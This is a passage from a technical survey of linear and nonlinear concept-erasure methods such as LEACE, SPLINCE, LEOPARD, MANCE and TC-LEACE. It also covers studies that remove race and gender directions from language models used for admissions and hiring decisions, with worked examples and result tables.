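In the earlier example, the total covariance is Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], the mean difference is δ = (1, 0) and the overall mean is zero. Then w is proportional to (1, −0.8), and LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂). It can leave x₂ unchanged because x₂ has the same mean in both groups, and it replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. The average squared change is the variance of x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36. Plain projection sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), and its average squared change is 1.

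Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector. In the example, it moves (0, 1) to (0.8, 1), which has length 1.28. When the researchers applied LEACE at every layer of language models, the vectors in some models grew until the output broke down. They fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection just enough to stop the total variance from growing. Any such blend still satisfies Pδ = 0.

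### Steering as erasure

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal vectors while the model runs, often along the difference between two group means. It can erase a concept by subtracting from each vector its component along v, the unit vector in that direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that this form of steering is a special case of LEACE.

The two-group formula shows that they agree when all entries have the same variance and are uncorrelated, because Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix and w is parallel to δ. In that case, LEACE subtracts the component along v, apart from a shift that is the same for everyone. If the entries are correlated, steering along the mean difference still makes the means equal but usually moves the vectors further than necessary.

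Steering with strength α subtracts α times the component and leaves (1 − α) times the mean difference. Only α = 1 erases the difference, while α = 0.5 leaves half of it and α = 2 reverses it.

### Frozen and retrained models

In the example, the two methods output (0.8x₂, x₂) and (0, x₂), which both contain only the information in x₂. More generally, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections remove the same directions, linear classifiers trained on their outputs without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions. LEACE's smaller change therefore helps mainly when the rest of the model stays frozen.

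LEACE increases a frozen language model's loss much less than orthogonal projection does. The *LEACE* paper tested both methods on LLaMA 7B by removing part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer, fitting the layers in order because each change alters what later layers receive. The model's text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with the corresponding orthogonal projections. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

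The gender experiment used BERT representations of the biographies from the earlier studies. After LEACE removed one direction, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than by guessing. R-LACE came close to this result but took about a hundred times as long. LEACE lowered the existing profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. It also lowered the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392.

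When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Retraining undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. Conditional leakage can explain this, since groups with equal means overall can still have different means within each profession. Anyone who reports a gap after erasure should therefore say whether they retrained the classifier.

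### SPLINCE and the task's own direction

LEACE takes no account of what the representation is for. If an attribute is correlated with the task, removing the attribute's mean difference also removes part of the difference between the task's classes. Holstege and colleagues address this with a method called SPLINCE, which first appeared under the name SPLICE. It adds a second condition to the first:

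PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Σ_xz is the covariance of the representation with the attribute, and Σ_xy is its covariance with the task label. Among the matrices P that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one with the smallest average squared change to the representation. No such matrix exists if the two covariances point in the same direction, because P can't both remove and preserve that direction.

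Suppose the two classes of a task differ in mean by (1, 1) in the running example. SPLINCE has to send (1, 0) to zero and keep (1, 1), so it sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). If a frozen classifier adds the two entries, the classes' average scores originally differ by 2. This difference falls to 1 after plain projection and 1.8 after LEACE, but stays at 2 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE changes the representations slightly more than LEACE does, with an average squared change of 0.40 compared with 0.36.

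Holsteg and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of three frozen Llama models. Each prompt mentions a profession, as in "the plumber wanted that", and the model continues with "he" or "she". Each profession has one score for how male it is by stereotype and another for how male it is by definition. The definition score separates "waiter" from "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means no effect.

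| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Definition: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the effect of stereotypes and slightly overshot, since values below 1 mean that stereotypically male professions now made "he" less likely. SPLINCE kept more of the effect of definitions than LEACE did. But keeping the covariance with a label does not keep the model's behaviour the same. Under SPLINCE, the effect of definitions grew by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3.

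SPLINCE also did better when the researchers retrained a classifier with a penalty on large weights. They trained BERT to recognise biographies of professors and varied how strongly being a professor was associated with being male. SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE on test data in which profession and gender were unrelated grew as the association got stronger. However, the researchers have no theory of when preserving the task covariance should help, and the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

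### Recovering the attribute after erasure

LEACE's guarantee holds for the data used to compute the means. On new data, the group means differ slightly because of sampling error in the estimates. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimate that the squared length of the remaining difference, in whitened units, is about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)) for d entries and n people, with a fraction p of them in one group. With 768 entries and 10,000 people in two equal groups, the squared length is 0.31. The best possible linear score could then reach an AUC of 0.65 on new data. A trained classifier would do worse because it has to estimate the direction from its own sample.

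A larger limitation is that the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example, with one group at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the other at (0, 1) and (0, −1), LEACE changes nothing because the group means are already equal.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to equalise the groups' whole distributions. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions and makes the groups as similar as possible. It measures similarity between two vectors with the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The quantity to minimise is

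(average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

In theory, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example with four points, projecting out the single diagonal direction (1, −1)/√2 makes them identical, because both groups end up at the same two positions, 0.71 and −0.71 along the other diagonal. Neither a mean difference nor a linear probe could have found the direction that was removed.

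Real attributes need many more. On the BERT biographies, a neural network predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Applying an orthogonal form of LEACE and then LEOPARD gave the best results, because LEOPARD alone is poor at removing a strong difference in means.

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
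|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM (earlier nonlinear method) | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM (earlier nonlinear method) | 56.4% | 51.4% |

Hiding gender from a neural network therefore lowered profession accuracy by at least 14 points, whereas hiding it from a linear classifier with LEACE lowered accuracy by one or two points. A milder setting that kept 350 dimensions reduced the gap between men and women from 0.156 to 0.104 and left profession accuracy at 72.7%. On tweets in African American English and Standard American English, LEOPARD did worse than the two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM. After LEOPARD, dialect could still be predicted with 57.2% accuracy, and accuracy on the happy-or-sad task fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. With either FaRM or KRaM, dialect accuracy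 was 53.7% and happy-or-sad accuracy was 73.9%. Both transform the vectors with neural networks, and Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest that a linear projection is too limited for attributes that a model encodes nonlinearly.

#### A separate direction for each example

Another approach moves each representation along its own direction. Iskander and colleagues introduced one such method, IGBP, in 2023. It repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves every representation to the probe's decision boundary, where the probe assigns the groups equal probability.

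Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, argue that such moves can push representations into regions where natural inputs never lie, which damages other information. Their method works in rounds:

1. Use a small neural network that predicts the attribute to compute, for each representation, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the nearest neighbours among the original representations, and the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
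3. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies within these main directions.
4. Reduce the representation's component along the result, without moving it further than a fixed fraction of its average distance to the neighbours.

A newly trained network replaces the old one every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes the two directions along which the groups' variances differ most.

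The tests covered 13 language models and three attributes, one of which was gender in the biographies. A newly trained neural network predicted the attribute to measure how much of it remained, and the comparison included only results where accuracy on a related task fell by at most one percentage point. On average, accuracy at predicting the attribute was still 19.1 points away from guessing after LEACE, 15.2 after INLP and 11.5 after IGBP. Running MANCE after these methods reduced the gaps to between 1.5 and 1.8 points. When profession accuracy was allowed to fall by up to five points, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to the level of guessing on 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, did so on none.

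These results probably overstate the performance of the methods that run in rounds. Avitan and colleagues evaluated every round on the test data and reported the one with the best erasure within the damage limit. LEACE produces a single result, so it could not benefit from this selection. The network that measured the remaining information had only one hidden layer of 128 units, and a stronger one might recover more.

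The evidence for their explanation is also incomplete. When up to three points of damage were allowed, a version without the restriction to neighbouring directions left the attribute predictable at about 10 points above guessing, compared with 0.0 for MANCE++. But this version also used the same step size for every example, so either change could account for the difference.

*LEACE* expresses doubt that anyone can stop all nonlinear classifiers from recovering an attribute without destroying the representation. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and finding and removing it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

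### When task and attribute are associated

INLP's developers had already tried to reduce conditional leakage, the attribute information that remains among people with the same task label. He et al. prove that if the task and the attribute are associated, guarding the attribute across the whole dataset always leaves some conditional leakage.

The main case is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, because this reveals past treatment. In the data, 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

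Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax contains no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Its average is then 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a tube. But this makes the average 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among patients without. Global guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. In general, they differ by

β(g₁ − g₀)

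where g₁ and g₀ are the score's averages for the two diagnoses, and β is the difference between the two groups' pneumothorax rates, here 0.77. The difference is zero only if β is zero or the score is useless for the diagnosis. So a representation can't be linearly guarded both globally and within each diagnosis and still carry a linear signal about the diagnosis.

A small example shows where the leakage comes from. In a sample of 100 patients, let x₁ be 1 for a pneumothorax and x₂ be 1 for a tube. The mean of (x₁, x₂) is (0.8, 1) with a tube and (0.2, 0) without, so the difference is δ = (0.6, 1). After LEACE removes δ, the only information left is x₁ − 0.6x₂.

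| Patients | Number | Original vector | Left after LEACE: x₁ − 0.6x₂ | Left after removing (0, 1): x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and tube | 40 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax only | 10 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Tube only | 10 | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

After LEACE, the average score is 0.2 for patients with a tube and for patients without one, as global guardedness requires. But among patients with a pneumothorax, those with a tube all score 0.4 and those without one all score 1, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can determine tube status from the score without error. The diagnosis has also become harder to detect. Patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube now score only 0.4 points above patients with neither, down from 1 point, and these are the two largest groups.

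Removing (0, 1) instead leaves only the diagnosis. Someone who knows the diagnosis can still guess tube status correctly for 80% of the patients, since most patients with a pneumothorax have a tube. No method that keeps the diagnosis can prevent this. He and colleagues call such guessing *imputation* and treat it as permitted, because it uses only the diagnosis, which the hospital has chosen to share.

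SPLINCE removes the same direction as LEACE and deliberately keeps the linear task signal, so some conditional leakage must remain. Nonlinear erasure has the same limitation. If a representation is completely independent of the attribute but still contains information about an associated task, it must contain some information about the attribute once the task label is known.

### TC-LEACE

The alternative is to guard the attribute only among people with the same task label. *Task-Conditional LEACE*, or TC-LEACE, computes the mean difference between the attribute groups separately for each task label. It whitens the data, removes these differences and undoes the whitening. With a binary task and a binary attribute, this removes at most two directions. The same transformation applies to everyone, so the hospital needs diagnoses to compute it but not to apply it to new images.

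He and colleagues tested it on 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, using representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The first two rows of the table show how well a classifier given the diagnosis can detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

| AUC for | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, same diagnosis, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
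| Tube, same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, all patients, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE leaked about as much as LEACE within each diagnosis but recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that a linear classifier lost with LEACE. Neither method came close to stopping a neural network from detecting tubes. Users who train a neural network to detect pneumothorax lose only about 0.02 with either method, so they have little reason to prefer one.

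The LEACE version would have passed the usual checks. A linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as it must. The AUC for all patients was 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, which seems to show that the representations contain no information beyond the diagnosis. By the same check, TC-LEACE looks worse than LEACE, although the difference comes from imputation.

Sampling error is the main reason the linear classifier scored 0.624 after TC-LEACE, despite the guarantee of equal means within each diagnosis. Only 170 images in the dataset show a tube without a pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available for computing the mean difference within that diagnosis. When the researchers later computed the transformations on the same images they tested, a linear classifier scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after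 LEACE.

They also tested a method that other researchers had proposed for medical representations, which subtracts from each vector the part that a regression on the attribute predicts. For a binary attribute, this shifts both groups to the same mean. The method raised a neural network's AUC for detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944, probably because the shift depends on each patient's own tube status and contains much of the difference between sick and healthy lungs. The vectors of patients with a tube but no pneumothorax therefore move to a region that contains no ordinary healthy images, which makes them easy to recognise.

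#### How often the choice matters

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA to test whether the result held beyond one hospital and one pair of labels. CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". The researchers chose 100 pairs of a task and an attribute in advance, and 85 had enough images for every combination of the two labels. The association |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was highest for smiling and high cheekbones. The representations came from four image models.

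After LEACE, the average AUC for detecting the attribute among images with the same task label was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. LEACE removed less than 9% of the original advantage over guessing. Most of what remained was nonlinear, since a linear classifier without the task label scored only 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces.

TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depended on the strength of the association. The researchers split the loss in task accuracy by whether the two images in a comparison had the same attribute value. In the third of the pairs with the strongest association, LEACE lost 0.031 to 0.039 AUC when the values differed, and TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss. In the weakest third, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Averaged over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant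 after correction for multiple tests.

Someone deciding between the two can estimate the loss from LEACE before erasing anything, using a formula from He and colleagues. The formula uses only the association and how well the original representations separate the task's classes within each attribute group. It explained 92% to 96% of the variation in loss across the CelebA pairs, but overestimated the loss on the X-rays, predicting 0.146 when the actual figure was 0.128.

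For fairness, the choice also depends on whether the task labels are trustworthy. Global guardedness requires linear scores to have the same average in every group. TC-LEACE requires this only among people with the same label, and keeps any association between the label and the attribute. That is reasonable when the label is a diagnosis experts assigned to an X-ray. But if the label records whom a company hired, and the company discriminated, TC-LEACE preserves the effect of that discrimination as part of the task.

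## Race and gender directions inside language models, 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments so far edited one vector per text or image, just before a classifier read it. A language model that screens job applicants has a vector for every token at every layer, and its decision is the next word it generates, "Yes" or "No". The prompt usually doesn't state the applicant's race, so the model can only infer it from proxies such as a name or a college. Two studies from 2025 removed race directions from models making such decisions. One edit failed when the researchers changed the layout of the prompt, while the other worked on résumés quite unlike the text used to derive it.

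### Where to make the edit

In these models, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model's associations with a name start in the vectors for that name. Several layers later, they reach the last token, where the model produces its answer.

This makes it hard to remove an attribute completely. If we project race out of the last token's vector at layer 10, the vectors of the name still contain it, and layer 11 can copy it back to the last token. Editing every token at every layer prevents this, but it requires a separate direction for each layer and means editing tokens such as "engineer" or "the", which nobody could label by race.

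Testing the result is easier. Both studies change an applicant's name, keep the qualifications the same and check whether the decision changes, as in the résumé experiments that SenSR imitates.

### Finding a subspace by swapping names

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tests two small models on made-up applicants. In one task, the model decides whether to admit an applicant to one of 20 universities, given their grade average and how many student clubs and strong recommendation letters they have. In the other, it decides whether to hire an applicant for one of 40 jobs. The applicant's first name suggests they are White, Black, Latino or Asian.

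The bias score compares the four decisions a model makes on the same qualifications under different names. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions, each coded as 0 or 1, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile that gets the same answer under every name contributes 0, a profile where one answer differs from the other three contributes 43, and a profile with two acceptances and two rejections contributes 50. Google's Gemma 2B scored 13.54 on admissions, so the name changed the outcome for between 27% and 31% of profiles. It admitted 62.0% of applicants with White names and 49.8% of those with Black names. Asking it not to discriminate raised the score to 19.60, and several other instructions made it reject nearly everyone.

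To find out where the model represents race, they used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a subspace whose contents have the same effect on the decision as the name does:

1. Take two profiles, a target and a source, with different names and qualifications.
2. Give the model the target's qualifications with the source's name, and record its decision. This is the decision that the edit should reproduce.
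3. Run the model on the unchanged target. At one layer and one token, replace the part of its vector that lies in a candidate subspace with the corresponding part of the source's vector.
4. Adjust the subspace until the decisions in step 3 match those in step 2 as often as possible.

With P as the projection onto the subspace, step 3 changes the target's vector h_t to

h′ = (I − P)h_t + P h_s

where h_s is the source's vector. For example, suppose vectors have two entries, the first for race and the second for qualifications. If the target is at (1, 3) and the source at (−1, 2), swapping the right subspace gives (−1, 3), which is the target's qualifications with the source's race. In practice the search learns a set of k orthogonal directions that span the subspace, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a version in which the researcher fixes k in advance.

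A probe or a mean difference shows that the vectors of two groups differ. Distributed alignment search also requires the difference to affect the model's decision, so it only works on a model that already treats the groups differently. Nguyen and Tan chose a prompt layout for each model partly because other layouts led the model to accept everyone, reject everyone or show no bias.

The researchers tried every layer and more than a dozen token positions. The swap worked best on the last token, where at layer 10 of Gemma's 18 layers it produced the right admissions decision for 85% of new pairs. On the last token of the name, it reached at most 66%, though they suspect this figure is too low because names of different lengths didn't line up.

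The subspace that worked best for debiasing had 500 of the vector's 2,048 dimensions. Making the means of four groups equal takes at most three directions, so this "race subspace" very likely contains much that has nothing to do with race.

### Averaging and projection

Nguyen and Tan then edited the last token's vector in two ways. *Race averaging* replaces the part inside the subspace with its average over applicants of all races, and *race projection* sets that part to zero. As controls, they averaged the whole vector and projected out a random 500-dimensional subspace.

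| Edit to Gemma 2B | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55.4% | 8.55 | 64.4% |
| Race averaging | 5.75 | 60.4% | 5.31 | 66.7% |
| Race projection | 2.60 | 62.9% | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Averaging the whole vector | 11.94 | 54.6% | 29.30 | 40.6% |
| Random projection | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.0% |

Projection did best on admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject every applicant, which counts as a perfect bias score. The random projection had the same result in both tasks. Evidently, deleting a quarter of the vector's dimensions can break the decision whatever they represent. Averaging disrupts the model less because it leaves the component at a value that the later layers normally receive.

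The whole-vector control gives every applicant in a batch the same vector at layer 10, yet in the admissions task the model still admitted 61.3% of applicants with White names and 48.0% of those with Black names. The later layers presumably copied the names and grades from earlier tokens again. If so, later layers can easily bypass an edit to one token at one layer.

The second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, was harder to debias. Swapping its best subspace gave the right decision less than 75% of the time. Race averaging lowered its admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58, but White applicants went from the least likely to be admitted to the most likely. In hiring, averaging widened and reversed the gap between Asian and White applicants. The model accepted 83% of Asian and 50% of White applicants before the edit, and 20% and 85% after it.

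### The same subspace in a different prompt

If the subspace represented race in general, it should also work on other prompts. Nguyen and Tan applied race averaging in three new settings, using the subspace they had learned from admissions prompts.

In hiring, it lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67 and raised acceptance by about 4 points. This is the best evidence for transfer, but projecting out a random subspace at the same layer also lowered the score, to 3.95.

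Presenting the same admissions facts as a bulleted list lowered acceptance from 41% to 4%. In prompts that stated the applicant's race, intervening on the race subspace lowered the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole vector lowered it nearly as much, to 5.05, so the improvement had little to do with the race subspace.

A subspace learned from lists lowered the bias score on ordinary sentences from 10.94 to 6.44 and left acceptance almost unchanged, but subspaces learned from sentences did not transfer well to lists. None of LLaMA's subspaces transferred usefully. Nguyen and Tan conclude that debiasing will probably have to be fitted to each setting.

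### Moving every token to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, knew of these failures and chose their training text accordingly. They computed their directions from a published set of synthetic decision scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, and tested them on real résumés. Their edit, *affine concept editing*, takes four steps at each layer:

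1. Average the vectors over all tokens in the texts about one group, and do the same for the other group. Call the results r₊ and r₋.
2. Divide each entry of r₊ − r₋ by the standard deviation of that entry, and scale the result to length 1. Call it u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along u, which is b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. When the model runs, move every token's vector to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

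They used one direction for race (Black and White) and one for gender (male and female), and applied both at every layer.

This edit differs from ordinary projection by including b. If the two groups average 102 and 98 along u, projection moves everyone to 0, a shift of about 100, while this edit moves everyone to 100, a shift of about 2. Both make the groups equal along u. In early trials, plain projection worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect this is because vectors in the Gemma-3 models are unusually long.

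The edit resembles LEACE but does not guarantee linear guardedness, which requires removing the mean difference itself. The rescaling in step 2 turns u away from that difference. For example, if the mean difference is (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, dividing gives (1, 2), or (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length 1. Removing this direction subtracts (1.2, 2.4) from the mean difference and leaves (0.8, −0.4), about a third of its original length. A linear probe could still use this remainder. Karvonen and Marks rescaled because it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models. Their stated aim is to keep race and gender from affecting decisions without erasing everything the model associates with them.

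### Realistic hiring prompts

The test used 111 résumés from information technology workers, with names and pronouns that signalled race and gender. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. In a plain prompt, these instructions seemed to work, and the average racial gap in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points. The gap returned when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and text from its careers page. With text from Meta, the gap reached almost 12 points in the most biased model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

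These gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, the opposite of what Nguyen and Tan had found for race in Gemma 2B. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed, its explanation never mentioned race or gender.

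The researchers could edit only models whose weights are public. The table gives the gap in points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Gap from names, before | After | Gap from colleges, before | After | MMLU accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
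| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | 3.7 |

The college columns come from anonymised résumés that mention an alumni group. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black, represented Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory represented White ones. Colleges also differ in prestige, so a gap between them may not be due to race. But the directions came from texts that contained none of these résumés, and removing those directions closed most of the gap, which suggests that the models were inferring race.

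Debiasing might work less well on other cues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The models inferred ethnicity from the languages people listed and gender from their hobbies, and résumés with Chinese or Caucasian male cues did better than those with Malay or Indian female cues. A direction for the contrast between Black and White Americans has no obvious use there.

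Karvonen and Marks report that the edit always brought the gap below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. This is true of averages over the four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For single instructions, the remaining gap reached 4.5 points for race (Gemma-3 12B with college cues) and 5.4 points for gender (the same model with names).

The edit also changed how many people got an interview. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B originally accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates, and after the edit it accepted 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain why both rates ended up above 59%. In Mistral, the rates became equal because acceptance of Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for White candidates hardly changed. An employer who adopts an edit like this should therefore expect to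 readjust the model's selectivity.

### Why only one edit transferred

The two studies differ in almost everything that could matter.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion |
| Groups | Four races | Black and White, male and female |
| Text used to find the directions | One prompt layout | Many kinds of decision |
| What the method looks for | An effect on the decision | A difference between averages |
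| Dimensions edited | 500 or 1,000 | One per attribute |
| Place of the edit | Last token, one layer | Every token, every layer |
| New value | Average or zero | Midpoint |
| Measure of bias | Any change in decision with the name | Difference in acceptance rates |
| Control with random directions | Yes | No |

The size of the subspace best explains the total rejections, since a random subspace of the same size also caused them. The size also makes poor transfer more likely, because a search that can use 500 dimensions but is run on only one layout can include features of that layout. Averaging over many scenarios cancels most of what is specific to any one of them.

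Where the edit is made probably matters as well. The layer at which the model gathers information about race at the last token may change with the prompt, in which case an edit at a single layer would miss it. Editing every token at every layer doesn't require guessing the right location.

Part of the contrast, though, comes from how the studies measure bias. Suppose that out of 100 résumés, a model accepts five only under a Black name and five only under a White name. The acceptance rates are equal, so Karvonen and Marks's gap is zero. But the name decided the outcome for ten people, and a two-group version of the bias score is 5. Some of the later study's success could be of this kind, with similar acceptance rates but names still deciding some outcomes.

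The two studies also tested transfer differently. Karvonen and Marks varied the company, the cue and the selectivity of the job, but always asked for a yes or no in a similar layout. They didn't test the switch from sentences to a list, where Nguyen and Tan's debiasing had failed to transfer. They also didn't compare their results with those from random directions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is specific to race and gender, although a single random direction would be unlikely to close an 11-point gap.

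Running both methods on the same model and prompts would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does, the results favour using few directions, varying the training text and applying the edit throughout the model, but they don't show which of these is essential.

### Choosing features instead of directions

Removing a direction for race may also remove a model's ability to recognise, for example, that a name is Korean, which a translator or search engine needs. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether stereotypes can be removed without losing this ability.

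They used *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's vectors as sums of directions from a very long list, with only a few active at a time. Each direction on the list is a *feature*, and researchers hope that features correspond to recognisable concepts. Setting a feature to zero changes only the vectors in which it is active, whereas projecting out a direction affects every vector.

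The researchers mainly tested Gemma-2-9B, which had to match names and professions to a race or gender. The name task tested recognition, while the profession task tested stereotyping, because any consistent link between a profession and a group is a stereotype. They measured stereotyping by how far the answers were from an equal split between groups. They then chose 100 features per layer to switch off, using one of two criteria. *Attribution* picks the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, and *correlation* picks those most active when a given group is present.

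Attribution worked better than correlation for race and gender. Switching off the features that mattered most for matching names to races reduced racial stereotyping of professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. Doing the same for gender reduced stereotyping by 6.1% and raised accuracy by 0.8%. Switching off features chosen by correlation on the task of matching professions to races lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and did little to reduce bias.

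Switching off the features that met both criteria could increase racial stereotyping by more than 95%. Education needed the opposite method from race and gender. In the education task, the model had to state the degree that a profession requires, and its answers were compared with US labour statistics. Choosing features by attribution increased the deviation from those statistics by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost every profession, while choosing them by correlation reduced it by 30.7%.

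Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms. Their evidence for gender is weak, because stereotyping hardly changed for most professions. The average for race combines decreases in stereotyping for engineers and developers with increases for janitors and carpenters. The result is also harder to interpret because many of the most influential features responded to formal or technical language and not to any demographic term, so switching them off may change much besides stereotypes.

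### Direct and indirect cues in single neurons

Unlike a feature, a neuron is one of the model's own computing units and requires no extra network. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for neurons related to race and ethnicity in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a linear probe on final-layer vectors averaged over tokens and used its weight vector for each group as that group's direction. They then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as the group's, and kept those that raised the probability of words related to the group.

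In one of their datasets, which consists of sentences from hospital notes, the direction depended heavily on whether the notes stated the patient's race or only mentioned a language or country. For Black patients, the direction from direct mentions was closest to words such as "African" and "black", and the direction from indirect mentions was closest to "Haiti" and "Caribbean". The indirect direction for White patients pointed to "Russia" and "Moscow" in all three models, because Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients in these notes. Projecting out this direction would mostly remove information about Russia.

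The models also made systematic mistakes when inferring race from indirect mentions. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, while Mistral's most common error was to label White patients as Black. Hu and colleagues forced the activity of the neurons for the wrongly chosen group to strongly negative values. When they used neurons found from direct mentions, the wrong label disappeared, and 75% to 100% of these cases became correct at the mildest setting. Using neurons found from indirect mentions removed only part of the error. At the strongest setting, 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable.

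This is weaker evidence of debiasing than it appears from the percentages. The model chose among three labels, and the edited neurons were in the last layers and promoted words such as "Asian". Reversing these neurons makes that word less likely as an answer, which leaves only two labels for a patient who is White. The task was also to name the patient's race, so the experiment didn't test whether the same edit would stop race from affecting a diagnosis. There were also only 27 cases of the main error for Qwen and 16 for Mistral. Hu and colleagues conclude that race is spread over many units and that editing a few is not enough.

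### Newer models with equal outcomes

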